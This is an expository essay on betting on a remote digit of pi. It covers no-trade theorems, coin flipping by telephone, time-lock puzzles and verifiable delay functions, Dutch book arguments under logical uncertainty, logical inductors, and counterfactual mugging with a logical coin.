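Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended the idea from beliefs to trades. Their theorem concerns traders who don't like risk for its own sake and have already made every exchange that would benefit them all. Each trader then receives some private information, and they agree about how to interpret such information. If it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is possible and that everyone accepts it, nobody can strictly gain from it, and traders who actively dislike risk won't trade at all. The only remaining reason to trade is the hope of an advantageous bet, and the others' willingness to take the opposite side is evidence that a trader hasn't found one. Milton Harris named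 this the Groucho Marx theorem, after Groucho's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

Their own example shows how the inference works. Two traders, Ann and Ben, can bet $1 at even money on whether A or B is true. Ann wins if A is true. A signal from 1 to 5 is related to the answer as shown below, but neither trader sees its exact value.

| Signal | Probability of this signal and A | Probability of this signal and B | What Ann sees | What Ben sees |
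|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the signal is 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, so to her A is twice as likely as B. Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, so to him B is twice as likely as A. Each expects to gain 33 cents, so they bet if they are naive.

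Ann and Ben lose their reason to bet once each considers what the other's acceptance implies. Ben would refuse if he saw a 1, because A would then have a probability of 80 per cent. So if Ann sees "1 or 2" and Ben accepts, the signal must be 2, and she would probably lose. She therefore refuses when she sees "1 or 2", and she also refuses when she sees a 5. By the same reasoning, Ben refuses when he sees a 1 or "4 or 5". If Ann sees "3 or 4" and Ben accepts, the signal must be 3, because he would have refused at 4. A and B are equally likely at 3, so the bet is worth nothing to either of them, and any dislike of risk is enough to stop it.

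### Whether the premises hold for a digit of pi

Neither theorem applies directly to the millionth digit. Both represent knowledge as a list of possible states of the world. For logically omniscient parties, the digit is the same in every state, so they have nothing to bet about. To use the theorems, we have to list "odd" and "even" as if both were possible and treat the stranger's calculation as an observation of which is true.

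The proofs still work after this change, because they only add up probabilities over a finite list of states. If the two parties share a prior of 1/2 and he wants only money, he offers her a bet on odd only when the digit is even. She should decline, just as she would if he had peeked at a coin. So the conclusion about a single digit does not require strict logical omniscience. The assumption of a shared prior is more doubtful. The parties can easily agree on 1/2 for one digit, but for a large set of connected mathematical claims they would also have to agree on which impossible combinations to list and how likely each one is.

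The traders must also be able to carry out the reasoning. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) notes that the literature after Aumann generally assumes that everyone can compute the correct revised probabilities, although this may be computationally intractable. Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two people with a common prior can agree within ε, with high probability, by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits. For ε = 0.1 that is a hundred bits, up to a constant factor, no matter how much each of them knows. Aaronson also gives a procedure that agents with limited computing power can imitate so well that nobody who examined their knowledge and the transcript could tell them from perfect Bayesians. However, the time this imitation takes grows exponentially in 1/ε⁶, which is a million for the same ε. The 2024 paper aims to find procedures that are feasible in practice.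 In one of them, the parties report only which action they would take, and they agree within ε with probability 1 − δ after on the order of 1/(εδ) rounds.

*For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003) comes closer to the case of a logical coin. Its two agents want to be Bayesians with a common prior but lack the computing power. If they agree that their estimates satisfy some easily checked consistency conditions, they can knowingly disagree about a quantity only if they also disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error. Such an error is the same in every state of the world, so the paper concludes that their disagreement isn't fundamentally about information. A digit of pi is also the same in every state. If the stranger announces that he is certain the digit is even and the bettor keeps to 1/2, their disagreement isn't about anything either of them has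 observed. Either she doubts his honesty or his arithmetic, or she has failed to infer from his certainty that the digit is even.

Critics of Milgrom and Stokey have objected to how much calculation the theorem requires of everyone. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) argues that assuming rational expectations means assuming every trader can calculate the equilibrium price, which removes the need to explain how prices form. This is a serious objection to the theorem as an account of markets, but it matters less for the $10 bet. The bettor needs only one step of the reasoning, which is that a man who knows the digit and wants her money would not have offered her the winning side.

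That step depends on his motives. The theorem deals with people whose only reason to trade is to gain at each other's expense. Omega usually has no stated motive, and a teacher might offer the bet to interest a class in pi. In such cases a may well equal b.

### Private tosses and random digits

Longer odds don't protect the bettor from somebody who can refuse them, so a remedy has to stop the offer from depending on the answer. In the simplest remedy, the stranger names the digit of pi and the stake, and commits to taking whichever side she leaves him. She then tosses a coin out of his sight and bets on odd if it lands heads and on even if it lands tails. She wins with heads if the digit is odd and with tails if it is even, so her chance is exactly 1/2 however long he spent choosing the digit, and she doesn't need any credence about pi.

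This is the fair coin that protected the weaker player in matching pennies. It works only if the stranger can't see or predict the toss and can't withdraw once she has named her side. It doesn't protect the stranger, because if she has secretly computed the digit, she can pretend to toss and name the winning side. He has to rely on her being unable to compute it.

Alternatively, the parties can first agree on sides and stakes and then draw the digit's position at random, say from the first million. The stranger may know all million digits, but until the draw he can't tell which one will count. Neither party may influence the draw, and about half of the digits in the range must be odd. He can count the odd digits and she can't, but this advantage is likely to be small. If 501,000 of the million digits were even, a $10 bet on odd would cost her 2 cents on average, and she could avoid that by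 tossing a coin for sides.

Drawing one position out of a million takes about 20 coin tosses, but a single toss in front of both parties would have settled the bet. Physical chance makes the bet fair in both remedies, so the digit could be replaced by one that everybody knows.

A purely logical remedy is for the stranger to commit to the digit of pi, the sides and the stakes before he computes anything. His credence is then 1/2 as well, so the offer can't depend on the answer. But he has no way to prove that he hasn't already computed the digit or looked it up. The bettor therefore needs a procedure in which extra computing power is useless to the stranger, or a problem so new that the stranger can't have solved it yet.

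### Coin flipping by telephone

Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, described a procedure of the former kind. Alice and Bob have just divorced and want to decide over the telephone who gets the car. Bob doesn't want to call heads and then hear Alice announce that the coin came up tails. *On the Computational Complexity of Coin Flipping*, which takes up the same story, begins its list of requirements with the condition that the transcript of the call must settle the outcome. Blum's procedure has four steps:

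1. Bob chooses two large secret primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. He sends Alice their product, n.
2. Alice picks a random number x that has no factor in common with n, divides x² by n, and sends Bob the remainder.
3. Four different numbers below n would have given the same remainder. A quantity called the *Jacobi symbol*, which anyone can compute quickly without knowing the primes, is +1 for two of them and −1 for the other two. Bob guesses the symbol of Alice's x.
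4. Alice reveals x. Bob checks that its square gives the remainder she sent, computes the symbol, and sees whether he guessed correctly.

With the small primes 7 and 11, n is 77. If Alice picks 2, she sends Bob 4. The numbers whose squares leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 77 are 2, 75, 9 and 68. The Jacobi symbol is −1 for 2 and 75, and +1 for 9 and 68. Bob knows the primes, so he can find all four numbers, but more computing power can't improve his guess because he would have received 4 whichever one Alice picked.

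If Bob guesses −1, Alice would like to claim that she had picked 9. But anybody who knows both 2 and 9 can factor n, because their difference, 7, and their sum, 11, are its factors. With large numbers too, the difference between two such roots always shares a factor with n. So she can switch numbers only if she can factor n, which Blum assumes is infeasible. He used primes of 80 digits and judged that a thousand of the fastest computers of 1980, working in parallel, could not factor their product in five years. Modern computers can factor numbers of that size, so the primes would have to be longer today.

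The bettor's protection therefore depends on which role the predictor plays. If the predictor plays Alice and can factor n, he can win every time. If he plays Bob, the bettor is safe however much the predictor can compute. Bob might still try to cheat by sending a number n for which all four candidates have the same symbol, since the remainder would then give away the answer. To test for this, Blum has Bob send 80 squares and Alice reply with 80 random signs. For each square, Bob must then produce a root with the sign she named. With a rigged n, he would pass with probability 1/2⁸⁰.

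The procedure also assumes that both parties have a source of true randomness. If the bettor generated x with a program that used a 32-bit seed, the predictor could try seeds, as with the online card room, until he found the x whose square she had sent.

One party may still hang up early. Once Bob has guessed, Alice knows who has won before he does, and completing the call only when she likes the result is another way of being selective. Blum deals with this by having the parties sign their messages, so that a court can force them to finish. Without a court, some unfairness seems unavoidable. Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues (2019), in *Verifiable Delay Functions*, cite tight bounds which imply that a cheat can bias a two-party coin flip of r rounds by on the order of 1/r.

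### Limiting the head start

The other way to deal with a faster party is to use a problem that is new when the parties agree the bet and takes longer to solve than he has before betting closes. An ordinary search problem won't do, because he can divide it among many machines. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) noted that a search for a secret key runs N times faster on N computers, and proposed repeated squaring instead. The solver squares a number, keeps the remainder on division by n, squares that remainder, and continues for t steps, where n is again the product of two secret primes. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the steps can't be run at the same time.

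With n = 77 and a starting number of 2, squaring ten times modulo 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The puzzle's maker can skip the squarings because he knows the primes, 7 and 11. He multiplies 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and calculates the answer as 2⁴ = 16. For everyone else, finding this shortcut is as hard as factoring n.

Suppose the parties bet on whether the final number is odd or even. If the stranger sets the puzzle, he knows the answer before he offers the bet, and the parties are no better off than with pi. A third party has to set it, and both must trust that person to destroy the primes and keep quiet. Even then, the stranger may have a faster machine. Rivest and colleagues thought this manageable in 1996, because consumer computers were within a small constant factor of the speed of those available to large intelligence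 agencies. They also had no proof that squaring can't be sped up by other means. Bitansky, Goldwasser and colleagues (2015), in *Time-Lock Puzzles from Randomized Encodings*, remark that there had been only one candidate construction in the 22 years since the idea was introduced. Even so, a puzzle can hold for a long time in practice. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest congratulated the people who had recently solved LCS35, a puzzle from the 1990s.

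The weaker party also has trouble settling the bet. If the squaring takes the stranger an hour, it may take her a day, and until she has done it she has only his word for the result. A *verifiable delay function* addresses this with a calculation that takes a prescribed number of steps in sequence, even on many processors, and has exactly one correct result, which anyone can check quickly. Boneh and colleagues' definition lets an opponent study the public rule for a long but limited time before he receives a random input. He must then have only a negligible chance of producing the correct output in significantly fewer than the prescribed steps. A digit of pi fails this test because its input never changes, so he can compute the answer beforehand.

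The main example is a lottery that takes its winning number from closing stock prices. A trader who can nudge k of the prices at the last moment can work out all 2ᵏ possible results and pick the one he likes. With ten prices, he has 1,024 to choose from. If the organisers use an hour-long calculation to turn the prices into the winning number, the market will have closed before he knows which nudges would help.

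Two people can make a coin in a similar way without a stock market. Adding together a number from each of them would not work, because whoever announced last could choose the total. The talk *Verifiable delay functions* lists this sort of joint generation among the broken methods. If each party instead sends a sealed number and opens it later, the last to open can refuse. Boneh and colleagues recommend Unicorn, a scheme by Arjen Lenstra and Benjamin Wesolowski. For the $10 bet, the parties would first fix the stakes and decide who has odd. Each would then publish a random number before a deadline. They would scramble the two numbers together by a public rule, put the result through the delay function, scramble the output again, and check whether it is odd or even. Neither could spoil the result by refusing to open a number, because both would already be public. The outcome is unpredictable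 as long as at least one of the numbers is.

Whether the bet is fair then depends on the length of the delay. Suppose the parties have ten minutes to publish their numbers, and the bettor believes that the stranger's machine is at most ten times as fast as an ordinary one. If she is right, a calculation that takes two hours on an ordinary machine takes him at least twelve minutes, so he can't finish before the deadline. Boneh and colleagues consider a tenfold advantage tolerable in a lottery because the organisers can lengthen the delay to allow for it. But if his machine is a hundred times as fast, he needs only 72 seconds. He can wait for her number, try several of his own on different machines, and publish one that makes him win. The bettor would see a random-looking number published before the deadline and a proof that the calculation was correct.

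## Sure-loss bets and the bookmaker who knows more mathematics

Private tosses and delay functions protect the bettor by changing the terms of the bet, without changing her credence of 1/2. Under the probability axioms, however, that credence is a mistake, because she ought to be certain of the digit's parity. According to the best-known argument for obeying those axioms, anyone who breaks them is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets, each acceptable to her, that together lose money however things turn out. If the argument covers the millionth digit of pi, a stronger party could exploit her uncertainty without making a selective offer.

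### The premises

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to a passing remark in Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". If the bets are tickets that pay $1 when a claim is true and nothing when it is false, the argument has four steps:

1. Someone with a credence of q in a claim is willing to buy or sell a ticket on it for q dollars.
2. If her prices break the probability axioms, there is a set of tickets, bought and sold at those prices, on which she is bound to lose. This is the Dutch book theorem.
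3. Credences that break the axioms therefore expose her to a sure loss.
4. So she ought to obey the axioms.

*Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Anna Mahtani, 2014) gives the example of Alan, who has a credence of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all of them are. A bookmaker sells him a ticket on each claim, for 60p and 50p, that pays £1 if the claim is true. Exactly one ticket pays, so Alan spends £1.10 to get £1 back. Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955 that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the probability axioms.

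Alan's bookmaker does not need to know anything about whales. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* requires that the opponent know the bettor's prices but have no information about the world that the bettor lacks. Without this condition, the argument would count reasonable prices as mistakes. Someone who has seen how a coin landed can take money from anybody who prices heads at 0.5, but that is no reason to think 0.5 was the wrong price.

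The stranger meets this condition, because all he has done is compute the digit. If the digit is even, it could not have been odd, so she is bound to lose the 50 cents she pays for a ticket on odd. On the strictest reading, that one ticket is a Dutch book. But the stranger had to know the digit to find it, while Alan's bookmaker found his just by looking at Alan's prices.

So whether the argument applies to her depends on what counts as a "sure" loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if it means a loss that people could foresee with their present knowledge, someone can give a necessary falsehood a positive credence without being open to a sure loss. If it means a loss that a mechanical procedure could always detect, the argument can't require certainty about every logical truth, because no procedure can decide for every sentence whether it is a logical truth.

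### Three bettors

Dana, Erin and Faye are unsure of some mathematical facts, and each will buy or sell $1 tickets at her own prices. They differ in how much an opponent must know to be certain of a profit.

| Bettor | Her prices | What the opponent must know | His sure gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | odd $0.50, even $0.50 | the digit | $0.50 on one ticket |
| Erin | prime $0.50, composite $0.30 | that one of the two must be true | $0.20 on two tickets |
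| Faye | A $0.60, B $0.30 | that A and B are equivalent | $0.30 on two tickets |

Dana is in the same position as the bettor with the $10 bet. Suppose an opponent sells her x tickets on odd and y on even, where a negative number means he buys from her. She pays (x + y)/2 dollars. If the digit is odd, she collects x dollars, for a net gain of (x − y)/2. If it is even, she collects y dollars, for a net gain of (y − x)/2. One gain is the negative of the other, so no combination of tickets loses in both cases.

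Erin sells tickets on two claims about a large whole number that she hasn't tested. Her opponent buys one ticket on each claim for a total of 80 cents. One of the tickets must pay $1, so he gains 20 cents without learning anything about the number. Erin could have found the mistake herself by adding her two prices.

Faye's claims concern M = 2ᵖ − 1, where p is so large that nobody has tested M. Claim A is that M is prime. Claim B is that M × 2ᵖ⁻¹ is a *perfect number*, one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. For example, if p is 3, M is 7, which is prime. M × 2ᵖ⁻¹ is then 7 × 4 = 28, which is perfect because 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14 = 28.

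Euclid and Euler between them proved that A and B are always both true or both false. Because M is odd, the divisors of M × 2ᵖ⁻¹, including the number itself, add up to the sum of M's divisors times (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵖ⁻¹), and the sum in parentheses equals M. The number is perfect exactly when this total is twice the number, or M × 2ᵖ. So M's divisors must add up to 2ᵖ, which is M + 1, and this happens exactly when M has no divisors except 1 and itself.

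Faye doesn't know this proof. An opponent who does can sell her A for 60 cents and buy B from her for 30 cents. If M is prime, he pays her $1 on A and collects $1 on B. If it isn't, neither ticket pays. He keeps 30 cents either way and never finds out whether M is prime. Someone who could test M would do better, since he could buy both tickets and gain $1.10 if M is prime, or sell her both and gain 90 cents if it isn't.

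As far as Faye can tell, A might be true and B false, in which case she would gain 70 cents. So Faye, like Dana, avoids a loss in at least one case she considers possible. But someone would have to know the answer to be sure of winning against Dana, whereas knowing a theorem is enough to be sure of winning against Faye.

Erin's mistake is obvious only because she has two prices. Spread over enough prices, the same kind of mistake is as hard to find as Faye's. A reader explains why in a comment on the LessWrong post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*. Suppose a seller offers $1 tickets on n claims, each of the form "p and not q and r", and each ticket pays n + 1 dollars if its claim is true. Someone who buys every ticket spends n dollars and gets back at least n + 1 if any claim is true, so the seller is bound to lose exactly when at least one of the claims has to be true. Checking for this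 is as hard as a standard problem in logic for which nobody knows a fast general method. If the claims use 40 different letters, checking by brute force means going through about a trillion combinations of true and false.

### Whether the loss shows a flaw

None of the three has to lose anything, since they can refuse to bet. Erin's prices would guarantee her a gain of 20 cents if somebody sold her both tickets for 80 cents. The philosopher Hájek calls the matching argument for breaking the axioms the "Czech Book Argument", though he also shows that a reworded Dutch book argument avoids it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further problem that someone can reject a set of bets even if he would accept each one alone. A man who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus might happily risk $2 on either of two bets but not $4 on both.

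For a logical coin, the weakest premise is that Dana will trade at her price with anybody. If the stranger's offer is evidence about the digit, as it was in the $10 bet, her credence changes when he makes it, and she has no reason to trade at the old price.

Some defenders of the argument imagine a bettor who must post a price and let her opponent choose which side to take. Suppose Dana posts a price of r dollars for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is odd, and her opponent knows the digit. He gains 1 − r by buying if the digit is odd, and r by selling if it is even. If Dana's credence in odd is 1/2, she expects to lose (1 − r)/2 + r/2, which is 50 cents whatever r is. Raising the price from 50 cents to $1 would replace a certain loss of 50 cents with an even chance of losing $1 or nothing.

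If she had some reason for a credence of 0.9 in odd, she would lose 18 cents on average by posting a price of 0.9, but only 10 cents by posting 1. She should then post 1, even though she is no more certain. So her best price against an informed opponent can differ from her credence, and the money she loses is a poor guide to whether the credence was reasonable.

Ramsey's wording suggests a better defence of the argument, in which the lost money only illustrates an inconsistency. He wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on the form in which the options were put to him. This describes Erin well, because her two tickets together are sure to pay $1 and she prices them at 80 cents. Faye has given two prices to what is really one ticket, though she couldn't have known it. Dana hasn't priced anything twice, and her prices add up to $1. The only complaint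 against her is that one price should have been $1 and the other zero.

Mahtani offers a stricter test of inconsistency, under which a bettor is incoherent only if she would accept bets that lose under every interpretation of the claims. An interpretation must keep the meanings of words such as "not" and "or", but it may change the others. Since "pi" and "odd" could mean something else, no bet on the digit loses under every interpretation, and Dana passes. Faye passes too, but Erin fails if "composite" is just short for "not prime".

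This test sorts the three bettors sensibly, but it is too lenient in some cases and too harsh in others. Someone who bets that a thing is both red and green all over is bound to lose, but she passes the test because the bet could win if "red" meant "round". The test also fails a person who prices a ticket at 90 cents on a true sentence of pure logic a million symbols long, because the sentence is true under every interpretation, even if she couldn't check it in a lifetime.

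### Savage's digit and Hacking's reply

Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a reprint of his 1967 article, discusses a remark by L. J. Savage about situations like Dana's. Savage observed that someone who had to risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory of personal probability. That would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. If Dana followed the theory and paid $15 for computer time to settle a $10 bet, she would lose $5 even if she won.

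The usual argument considers only worlds that obey the laws of logic, and the digit has the same parity in all of them. Hacking's answer was to include every world the bettor hasn't yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. A sure loss is then a loss in all of those worlds.

A theorem of Bruno de Finetti turns this into an exact rule. For each case she hasn't ruled out, write a list with a 1 for every claim that is true in it and a 0 for every claim that is false. Her credences are safe from a Dutch book exactly when they are a weighted average of these lists. The rule treats the three bettors as follows:

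- Dana has two open cases, (1, 0) for odd and (0, 1) for even. Her prices, (0.5, 0.5), are halfway between them.
- Erin also has the cases (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every average of these adds up to 1, and her prices add up to 0.8.
- Faye has four open cases, (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Her prices, (0.6, 0.3), are the average with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0.4.

Before Faye learns the proof, only Erin is at fault. Once Faye learns it, only (1, 1) and (0, 0) remain. The two numbers are equal in any average of those pairs, so she has to change at least one price.

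*Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reaches a similar position by imagining a bookmaker who knows only as much logic as the bettor. Once they both know that "not φ" leads to a contradiction, the bettor must give φ a credence of 1. If only the bookmaker knows this, he can still take her money, but his success no longer counts against her.

Dogramaci worries that a norm of this kind is empty because, for any proposition, there is somebody who can't rule out that it's false. But the norm still constrains each particular person. Erin knows that her number is prime or composite, and she has still mispriced bets on it.

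A more serious worry is that the norm rewards people who don't think. Someone who has never noticed how "A or B" is related to A and B hasn't ruled out any of the eight combinations of true and false for the three sentences, and she may think "A or B" less likely than A. Hacking's defenders can reply that she should have thought longer, since a few seconds of thought takes little effort and could save her from bad bets. This also explains why Dana may be excused for not computing a digit but Erin can't be excused for not adding two numbers.

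Critics also suspect that the norm still demands a limited form of omniscience. It requires a person to be certain of anything that is true in all the cases she hasn't ruled out, and she might not notice that it is. The standard answer is that nobody rules out a case without realising it. That is believable when there are four cases, but less so when somebody has made thousands of separate deductions and never combined them.

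Even if these replies succeed, the norm gives Dana little guidance, because prices of 0.9 for odd and 0.1 for even are also an average of her two cases. The norm also doesn't determine which price Faye should use for both tickets once she knows the proof.

### Prices that no fast trader can beat for ever

Garrabrant and colleagues deal with this lack of guidance by judging prices over a long series of bets. Their *logical inductor* is a program that posts daily prices for tickets on mathematical claims, while another program gradually lists theorems. *Traders* are programs that buy and sell at those prices. On day n, a trader may use only *polynomial time*, which means a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of n.

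Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's tickets under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems listed so far, much as Hacking considers the worlds a person hasn't ruled out. A trader *exploits* the market if the possible values of its trades never fall below some fixed level but grow without limit. A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

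If Faye kept her two prices forever, a trader could wait for the proof to appear on the list and then sell one A and buy one B every day. Its gain would grow without limit, reaching $30 after a hundred days and $3,000 after ten thousand. A logical inductor must therefore bring the two prices together eventually, even if nobody ever tests M. But it could leave them 30 cents apart for the first ten thousand days, because a total gain of $3,000 is finite.

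Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a program exists. Each day it combines a growing list of budget-limited traders into one and looks for prices at which this combined trader has practically nothing to gain. The traders must respond smoothly to prices, because otherwise such prices might not exist. For example, a trader that bought tickets on odd whenever they cost less than 50 cents, and sold them otherwise, would have something to gain at every price.

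Their result on pseudorandom sequences comes closest to justifying Dana's 0.5. Suppose that on day n the market prices a ticket on the claim that the 2ⁿ-th digit of pi is odd. If half of these digits are odd in the long run, and no efficient rule for choosing betting days can select a set with a different share, then the price of each day's new ticket approaches 50 cents. As with other claims that pi's digits look random, nobody has proved that this condition holds.

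The theorem shows that the price approaches 50 cents but doesn't give a date by which it will be close, which matters for a single bet. On day 20, the ticket is on the 1,048,576th digit. Machin's formula needs roughly 4²⁰ steps to compute that digit, or about a trillion, and a trader allowed n¹⁰ steps has about ten trillion, which is enough. From day 23 that trader no longer has enough steps, but one allowed a higher power of n can continue for longer.

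A stranger who is not limited to polynomial time can compute every digit, so he can buy or sell at about 50 cents and gain about 50 cents a day forever. The criterion permits this because it rules out exploitation only by polynomial-time traders. The result on pseudorandom sequences doesn't cover selective offers either, because it applies to lists of claims that an efficient rule can generate. A stranger who offers tickets that pay if a digit is odd, but offers them mainly for even digits, has to compute the digits to make his list, and far fewer than half of the digits on it may be odd.

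The program that Garrabrant and colleagues construct also takes far longer to run than the traders it guards against, so a bettor who could run it would already be the stronger party. Garrabrant's argument that no predictor can dominate every rival in its own class of running times suggests that this longer running time would be hard to avoid.

### Learning what a bet is worth

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, is about choices instead of market prices. An agent faces a series of decisions. For each one, it chooses an option and estimates its reward, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. *Hypotheses* are efficient programs that recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it.

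The theory requires two things of a rational agent. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis's recommendations, and the results must fall short of the predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent learns to value random and pseudorandom lotteries at their expected reward. If it could choose every day between 40 cents and a $1 ticket on a new remote digit, it would come to prefer the ticket if the digits looked random to it.

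An agent of this kind could also learn to be wary of a selective stranger. If only a fifth of the bets he offers are winners, a hypothesis that predicts a return of 50 cents from taking his $1 ticket will be too high, because the average return is 20 cents. The agent can learn this from its results without knowing his motives. But it has to accept some losing bets to do so, and the guarantee again concerns the long run, so it doesn't help someone who receives a single offer.

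### Speed and mathematical knowledge

If the three bettors posted their prices on a public exchange, different people would profit from them. Anyone can add Erin's two prices, so the 20 cents would go to whoever's order arrived first, and connection speed would matter more than computing speed. Faye's prices could stay posted for years before somebody who knew the theorem saw them, and that person would need a fast connection only if a rival also knew the theorem.

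A sure profit from linked claims is therefore weak evidence that the winner knows more mathematics than the loser. The evidence is stronger if the prices stood for a long time while others were free to trade on them, because speed alone would then have been no advantage. Nobody could find a mistake in Dana's prices just by studying them, so a trader would have to compute the digit to be sure of taking her money.

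## Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin

In the bets so far, the bettor's payoff has depended on the digit and on the side she takes. In counterfactual mugging, it also depends on what she would have done if the answer had been different. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) presents the problem with an ordinary coin. Omega, who never lies and can predict anyone's choices, tells a player that he has tossed a fair coin and it landed tails. He asks her for $100 and offers nothing in return. He adds that if the coin had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, provided he had predicted that she would pay after tails.

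Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. If the player had known about the deal in time, she could have committed herself to paying by signing a contract that fined her $1,000 for refusing. But she first hears of the game after the toss, when the $10,000 is out of reach and paying only costs her $100, and Omega will never play it with her again. A player who goes by what she now knows refuses, while an *updateless* player pays because she follows the policy that looked best before she learned how the coin had landed.

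A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a rival called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose a player expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying is then worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33 per cent. Defenders of paying answer that Omega has appeared and No-mega hasn't, and that for every No-mega you can imagine an opposite being who rewards payers. That seems right, but the objection shows that the $4,950 depends on probabilities the player held before Omega spoke, which are fairly clear for a coin toss but not for a digit of pi.

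### From a coin to a digit of pi

Later in 2009, Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. Omega says he has computed the digit and found it even, and he asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, he would have given $10,000 to a player who would pay the $100 when it was even. *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) calls this variant *counterlogical mugging*.

With a logical coin, Omega would pay the $10,000 only in a situation that is mathematically impossible. A world in which an ordinary coin landed heads is consistent, but a world in which the 10,000th digit of pi is odd would contradict the definition of pi. Omega also computed the digit before he spoke, and the player may be able to check it. Knowing the digit in advance would make an ordinary bet unfair if Omega used it to choose which bets to offer, but the thought experiment stipulates that he would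 have played the game whatever the digit was.

Nesov thought at first that the change made no difference. He designed the variant to attack the intuition that a coin could have landed either way while a logical truth could not have been otherwise. A player who doesn't know the digit can work out what to do in either case, just as she can with a coin, and he saw no reason for her to answer the two problems differently.

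### A program that will be asked to pay

The main argument for paying compares the player to someone who writes a program to play in her place. It appeared as a comment on Wei Dai's *a problem about bargaining and logical uncertainty*, a puzzle about a deal between two agents, and then in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*. It goes as follows:

1. A good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to doing, if it had been given the chance.
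2. Making a commitment is like writing a program that will act on one's behalf.
3. Suppose a writer has to produce a program that will face Omega over the millionth digit of pi. She can't compute the digit, but the program will have as much computing power as it needs. She collects whatever it wins and covers whatever it loses.
4. Omega asks for money only if the digit is even. All that matters about the program is whether it pays when he asks, so the writer has to supply a single bit.
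5. Supplying that bit amounts to accepting or declining a bet in which she wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. At a credence of 1/2 the bet is worth $4,950, so she writes a program that pays.
6. By the first step, an agent who has already computed the digit should do what that program would do.

The writer's exact credence hardly matters, because the bet is worth taking unless her credence in odd is below 1 in 101.

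Having the program compute the digit would help her in a straight bet, but not against Omega. If the program wins $10 for naming the parity correctly and loses $10 for getting it wrong, one that computes the digit always wins, while one with a fixed answer breaks even on average. Against Omega the calculation is useless, because it can only show that the digit is even, which already follows from his request. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) takes both results as requirements, so an agent following a good theory should pay Omega but still compute the digit before a straight bet. An agent that simply kept its old credence of 1/2 would get the straight bet wrong. The notes propose that the agent choose which program to run next, instead of choosing an action directly, so that it can choose one that does the calculation when this helps.

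The argument depends mostly on its first step. The writer clearly does well to produce a program that pays, but it doesn't follow that the program has any reason of its own to hand over $100 once it has a proof that the digit is even. One participant in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* distinguished the question of what kind of agent to build from that of which decision theory to follow. He thought it was very likely right to build an agent that uses the writer's old credences, but found it much harder to say which decision theory to follow.

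However, an agent that rejects the first step and refuses to pay is *reflectively inconsistent*. If it had been able to rewrite itself before computing the digit, it would have turned itself into an agent that pays. Accepting the step also has a drawback, because even a powerful program, to which the parity of the millionth digit may be as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, would have to give money away for the sake of a case it knows to be impossible.

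### Nesov's objection

In the discussion of Wei Dai's problem, Nesov argued against his own earlier view. He now said that a player learns where she is from an observation, but not what exists. If she sees a coin land tails, she learns that she is in the tails branch, but the heads branch matters as much as before, so she should pay the $100. She can use an abstract fact, such as the parity of a digit, to learn which branches exist. Once she calculates that the digit is even, the odd branch is worth nothing and her $100 can't benefit anyone there, so she should keep it.

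A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* makes a similar distinction with boxes and calculators. A box that the player finds empty may be full in other possible worlds, but if a calculator shows her that the digit is even, every working calculator in every possible world will show the same.

Nesov also questioned whether the writer's choice was only one bit, since she could write a program that computes the digit and then acts on it. Another participant replied that Omega's request already reveals the parity, so the program can only pay or refuse. Nesov accepted this but said that the program should then refuse, because if it ever reaches the point where Omega asks for money, the branch that was supposed to justify paying does not exist.

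The writer doesn't know this when she chooses the bit, though. To her, each parity has a probability of 1/2, so choosing to refuse would mean giving up an even chance of $10,000 to avoid an even chance of losing $100. The odd branch is worth nothing only to someone who has done the calculation. Nesov's objection is therefore that a better-informed agent doesn't have to honour what a worse-informed one would have chosen, not that the writer's arithmetic is wrong.

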